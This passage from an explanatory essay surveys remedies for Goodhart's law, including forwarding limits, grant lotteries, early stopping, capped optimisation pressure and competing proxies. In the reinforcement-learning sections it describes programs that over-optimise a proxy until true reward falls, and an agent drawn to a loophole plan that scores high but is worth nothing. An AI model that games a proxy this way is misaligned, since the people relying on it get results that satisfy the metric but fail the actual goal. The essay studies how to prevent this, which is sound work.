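De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of a forwarding limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using networks built from about 6,500 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. One user shared a message, and everyone who saw it had some chance of passing it on. Limiting each person to five groups instead of 256 slowed the spread by a factor of up to 100, but a message still reached nearly everyone if people were likely enough to forward it. The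 delay could still help, because 80% of the images in the real groups circulated for two days or less, so people may lose interest in a slower message before it spreads widely.

Friction slows true messages as well as false ones, and Facebook users who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news as a result. WhatsApp's focus on heavily forwarded messages may reduce this problem. De Freitas Melo and colleagues report that fact-checkers examined 61 of the most widely shared images in Brazilian political groups and found that only 10% were true.

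### Randomness

Adding small random changes to a model's inputs or parameters during training makes it harder for the model to fit accidental details. Sohl-Dickstein's social versions of this remedy include surprise tests in schools and a lottery for competitive jobs, in which a candidate's chance falls gradually as their rank gets worse. If about 10 candidates are outstanding, each candidate's chance is proportional to 1/(10 + rank). With an ordinary cutoff at 10 places, moving from 11th to 10th turns certain rejection into certain success. In the lottery, the same move raises a candidate's chance by only 5%, so candidates have much less reason to spend weeks polishing an application.

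A simpler design is to draw lots among everyone who passes a threshold, which limits the damage when the proxy overrates bad options. If a tenth of applicants pass, any type of applicant is, on average, at most ten times as common among the winners as among all applicants. So if one applicant in 10,000 would be a disaster, at most about one winner in 1,000 will be, even if disastrous applicants get the highest marks. Always taking the top scorer could pick a disaster every time. But a lottery wastes information when the top scorers are the best applicants.

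The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began testing this design in 2022 for grants of £10,000. Its fellows decide which applications are good enough, and the Academy then chooses among those by lottery. It hoped this would make the process simpler and more transparent and reduce assessors' work.

Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after four rounds of the lottery, more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. The lottery probably changed who won by changing who applied, rather than through the draw itself. An analysis of earlier rounds, described in Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky-dip for research funding*, found that drawing lots would have made no difference to awards by ethnicity, gender,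 institution or location.

None of this shows whether the lottery produces better research, which is the goal. The British Academy has promised to analyse what the grants achieve once the trial is over. Data on how long people spend on their applications would also be useful. Each applicant has less reason to polish a proposal that is already good enough, but the total time could still rise if many more people apply.

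### Stopping early

Researchers often track a model's performance on a separate set of examples during training and stop when it starts to get worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the "single most effective tool" against catastrophic overfitting. His social versions include suspending share trading when prices swing wildly, setting short deadlines for grant proposals and banning election coverage for the last 48 hours of a campaign. Only the first responds to a sign of trouble, while the other two limit effort in advance.

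Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop optimizing a proxy without measuring the goal. They trained programs in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, with a true reward and proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure to optimize the proxy increased. They counted any fall from the peak, so the programs didn't necessarily end up below their baseline.

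Their explanation is geometric, and a walker in a fenced field can illustrate it. She wants to get as far north as possible, but her faulty compass sends her north-east. At first she gets further north. When she reaches a fence, she follows it in whichever direction still takes her further north-east, even if that also takes her slightly south. The fences represent the limits on what a program can do, and the compass error represents the angle between the proxy and the goal.

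If the walker knows that her compass is off by at most 45 degrees, she can avoid losing ground without knowing where north is. In the open field, each step takes her a full step north-east. She should stop when a step along the fence takes her less than 71% as far in that direction. In general, this threshold is the sine of the largest possible error, so it is 50% for a maximum error of 30 degrees and 17% for 10 degrees.

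This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as continuing might set back any goal consistent with the compass. If the walker had wanted to go east, following the fence would have helped her. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

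The stopping rule also depends on a correct estimate of how much the proxy differs from the true reward. If the difference is larger than estimated, pursuing the proxy could do as much harm as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the difference by having experts judge the true reward directly, which may be expensive.

Neth proposes a less formal version, in which people build the best proxy they can, pursue it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether things are improving, not how good they are. This method doesn't guarantee a gain, since a bad proxy can do harm from the start. A law or an institution's rules may also force people to continue after they have noticed the harm.

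### Less capability

A model that is too small to fit every quirk of its training data can't overfit badly. Sohl-Dickstein suggests limits on campaign spending, on the number of people in a lobbying group, and on the computing power used to train AI systems.

Marklund and colleagues argue for such limits on theoretical grounds. Their limited agent starts with the plans that would look best to someone who knew nothing about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. It may favour plans with high proxy scores, but it incurs a penalty that grows with how strongly it favours them. It chooses each plan with a probability proportional to *e*^(pressure × proxy score).

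Suppose 1,000 plans look equally promising. Of these, 499 are good plans, worth 0.6 each, and score 1 on the proxy. Another 500 are worth 0.4 each and score 0. The last one exploits a loophole, so it scores 3 but is worth nothing.

| Pressure | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.01 |

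Optimising lightly works better than either choosing at random or optimising hard. This is an example of Goldilocks' Law, the earlier result that even a proxy with very little information about the goal can beat the baseline. The proof assumes that there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and that some plans may turn out better than others that looked equally good in advance.

The theorem doesn't specify which proxy to choose or how much pressure is right, and the gain could be tiny. The claim that full optimisation ends in catastrophe comes from Marklund and colleagues' other theorem, which requires much stronger assumptions. They acknowledge that limiting an AI system limits the good it can do.

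### More capability

Making a model much bigger can reduce overfitting, as double descent shows. The social counterpart is for a society to become so capable that the goal and the proxy no longer conflict. Sohl-Dickstein's most sensible example is research into clean energy, which could let people use more energy without more pollution. Another of his examples, which he calls dystopian, is putting cameras in every building so that everyone can trust everyone else. Drugs that reduce appetite may similarly reduce the harm from plentiful food.

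Extra capability helps only if some of it goes toward the goal. If the content site's limit doubled from 100 to 200, maximising revenue and engagement would give a total of 20, up from the original 18, but diversity and well-being would still be zero. If all four features had instead grown by the same proportion within the new limit, the total would have been about 25. Sohl-Dickstein warns against "blindly making [our institutions] better at pursuing misaligned goals". He also says this remedy may offer no comfort to people worried about very powerful AI.

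### Many proxies at once

Neth's proposals involve one proxy at a time, with someone in charge of replacing it. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue for many proxies that compete and keep changing. They also want the people or systems pursuing these proxies to spend some time apart, since constant contact makes their ideas alike.

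One of their examples is the brain, which has separate circuits for goals such as eating, drinking and mating. Each goal is a rough proxy for evolutionary success, and the goals work better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction. Another example is a group of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against each other. If they all learn to play rock, paper soon takes over, then scissors, and the group repeats this cycle without improving. A more varied group forces each program to find better strategies. A third example is research showing that human groups solve problems better if members work alone before they combine their solutions.

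These examples make the idea plausible, but none compares how a goal fares under one proxy with how it fares under many. Several proxies can also omit the same part of the goal. A hospital that tracks waiting times, costs and readmissions could still miss that its patients are in pain. Neth makes the same objection.

If everyone follows a single proxy and it goes wrong, it misleads them all until somebody intervenes. With ten competing proxies, one failure does less damage, and the other nine provide something to compare it with. But something still has to weed out the failures. In evolution, failure at the goal does this automatically, because animals whose appetites mislead them leave fewer offspring. In a government department, a bad performance indicator can survive for decades unless somebody notices the harm it causes.

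### Noticing that the goal is falling

Neth acknowledges that this is difficult. The goal may be hard to measure, the harm may come late, and something unrelated may have caused it. Several cases described earlier would have defeated an attentive person:

- **Small effects.** In the diabetes trial ACCORD, about 5% of patients died under intensive treatment and 4% under standard treatment. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes roughly 6,700 patients in each group, so a doctor with a few hundred patients would have had no chance of noticing it.
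- **Delay.** The harm to weak pupils in Texas schools that sought a high rating showed up in their earnings at 25, years after they had left school.
- **False reports.** Chinese officials who saw the harvest fail had good reason to hide it.

A good monitoring system therefore needs a comparison group, enough participants, and a data collector who gains nothing from a good result. Its measure may also need replacing over time. If a town began paying libraries according to its reading survey, it would need another way to find out whether people were reading more.

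Friction, lotteries and limits on capability don't require anyone to notice harm as it happens, so they are attractive when monitoring is poor. But someone still has to decide how strict to make them. A limit that is too loose lets the harm continue, and one that is too tight prevents benefits without anyone seeing what was lost.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The first step is to compare the goal with its baseline. If more than one row of the table applies, it makes sense to start with the remedy that is easiest to reverse.

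| Situation | First remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is above its baseline and still rising | Keep the target, even if it is crude | Missing the turning point later |
| The goal has passed its peak but is above its baseline | Reduce the pressure | Abolishing the target and losing the gain |
| The proxy drains something people can measure | Add that thing to the proxy, or set a minimum for it | People game the new measure |
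| The highest scorers are often bad | Draw lots among all who pass a threshold | Passing over options that really are the best |
| The harm comes from sheer volume | Add friction | Slowing useful activity too |
| The goal and the proxy compete for something scarce | Provide more of it | The proxy absorbs the extra as well |
| The harm would be sudden, permanent or slow to appear | Limit the pressure in advance | Giving up benefits unnecessarily |
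| The goal is below its baseline at every pressure tried | Drop the proxy | Replacing it with something worse |

The first row is easy to overlook because a crude target that works can still look bad. England's four-hour emergency target probably saved lives, but an official who saw only the gaming might have abolished it. Before replacing a target like this, officials should ask whether the new one would help patients more, and whether hospitals could more easily meet it without treating anyone sooner.
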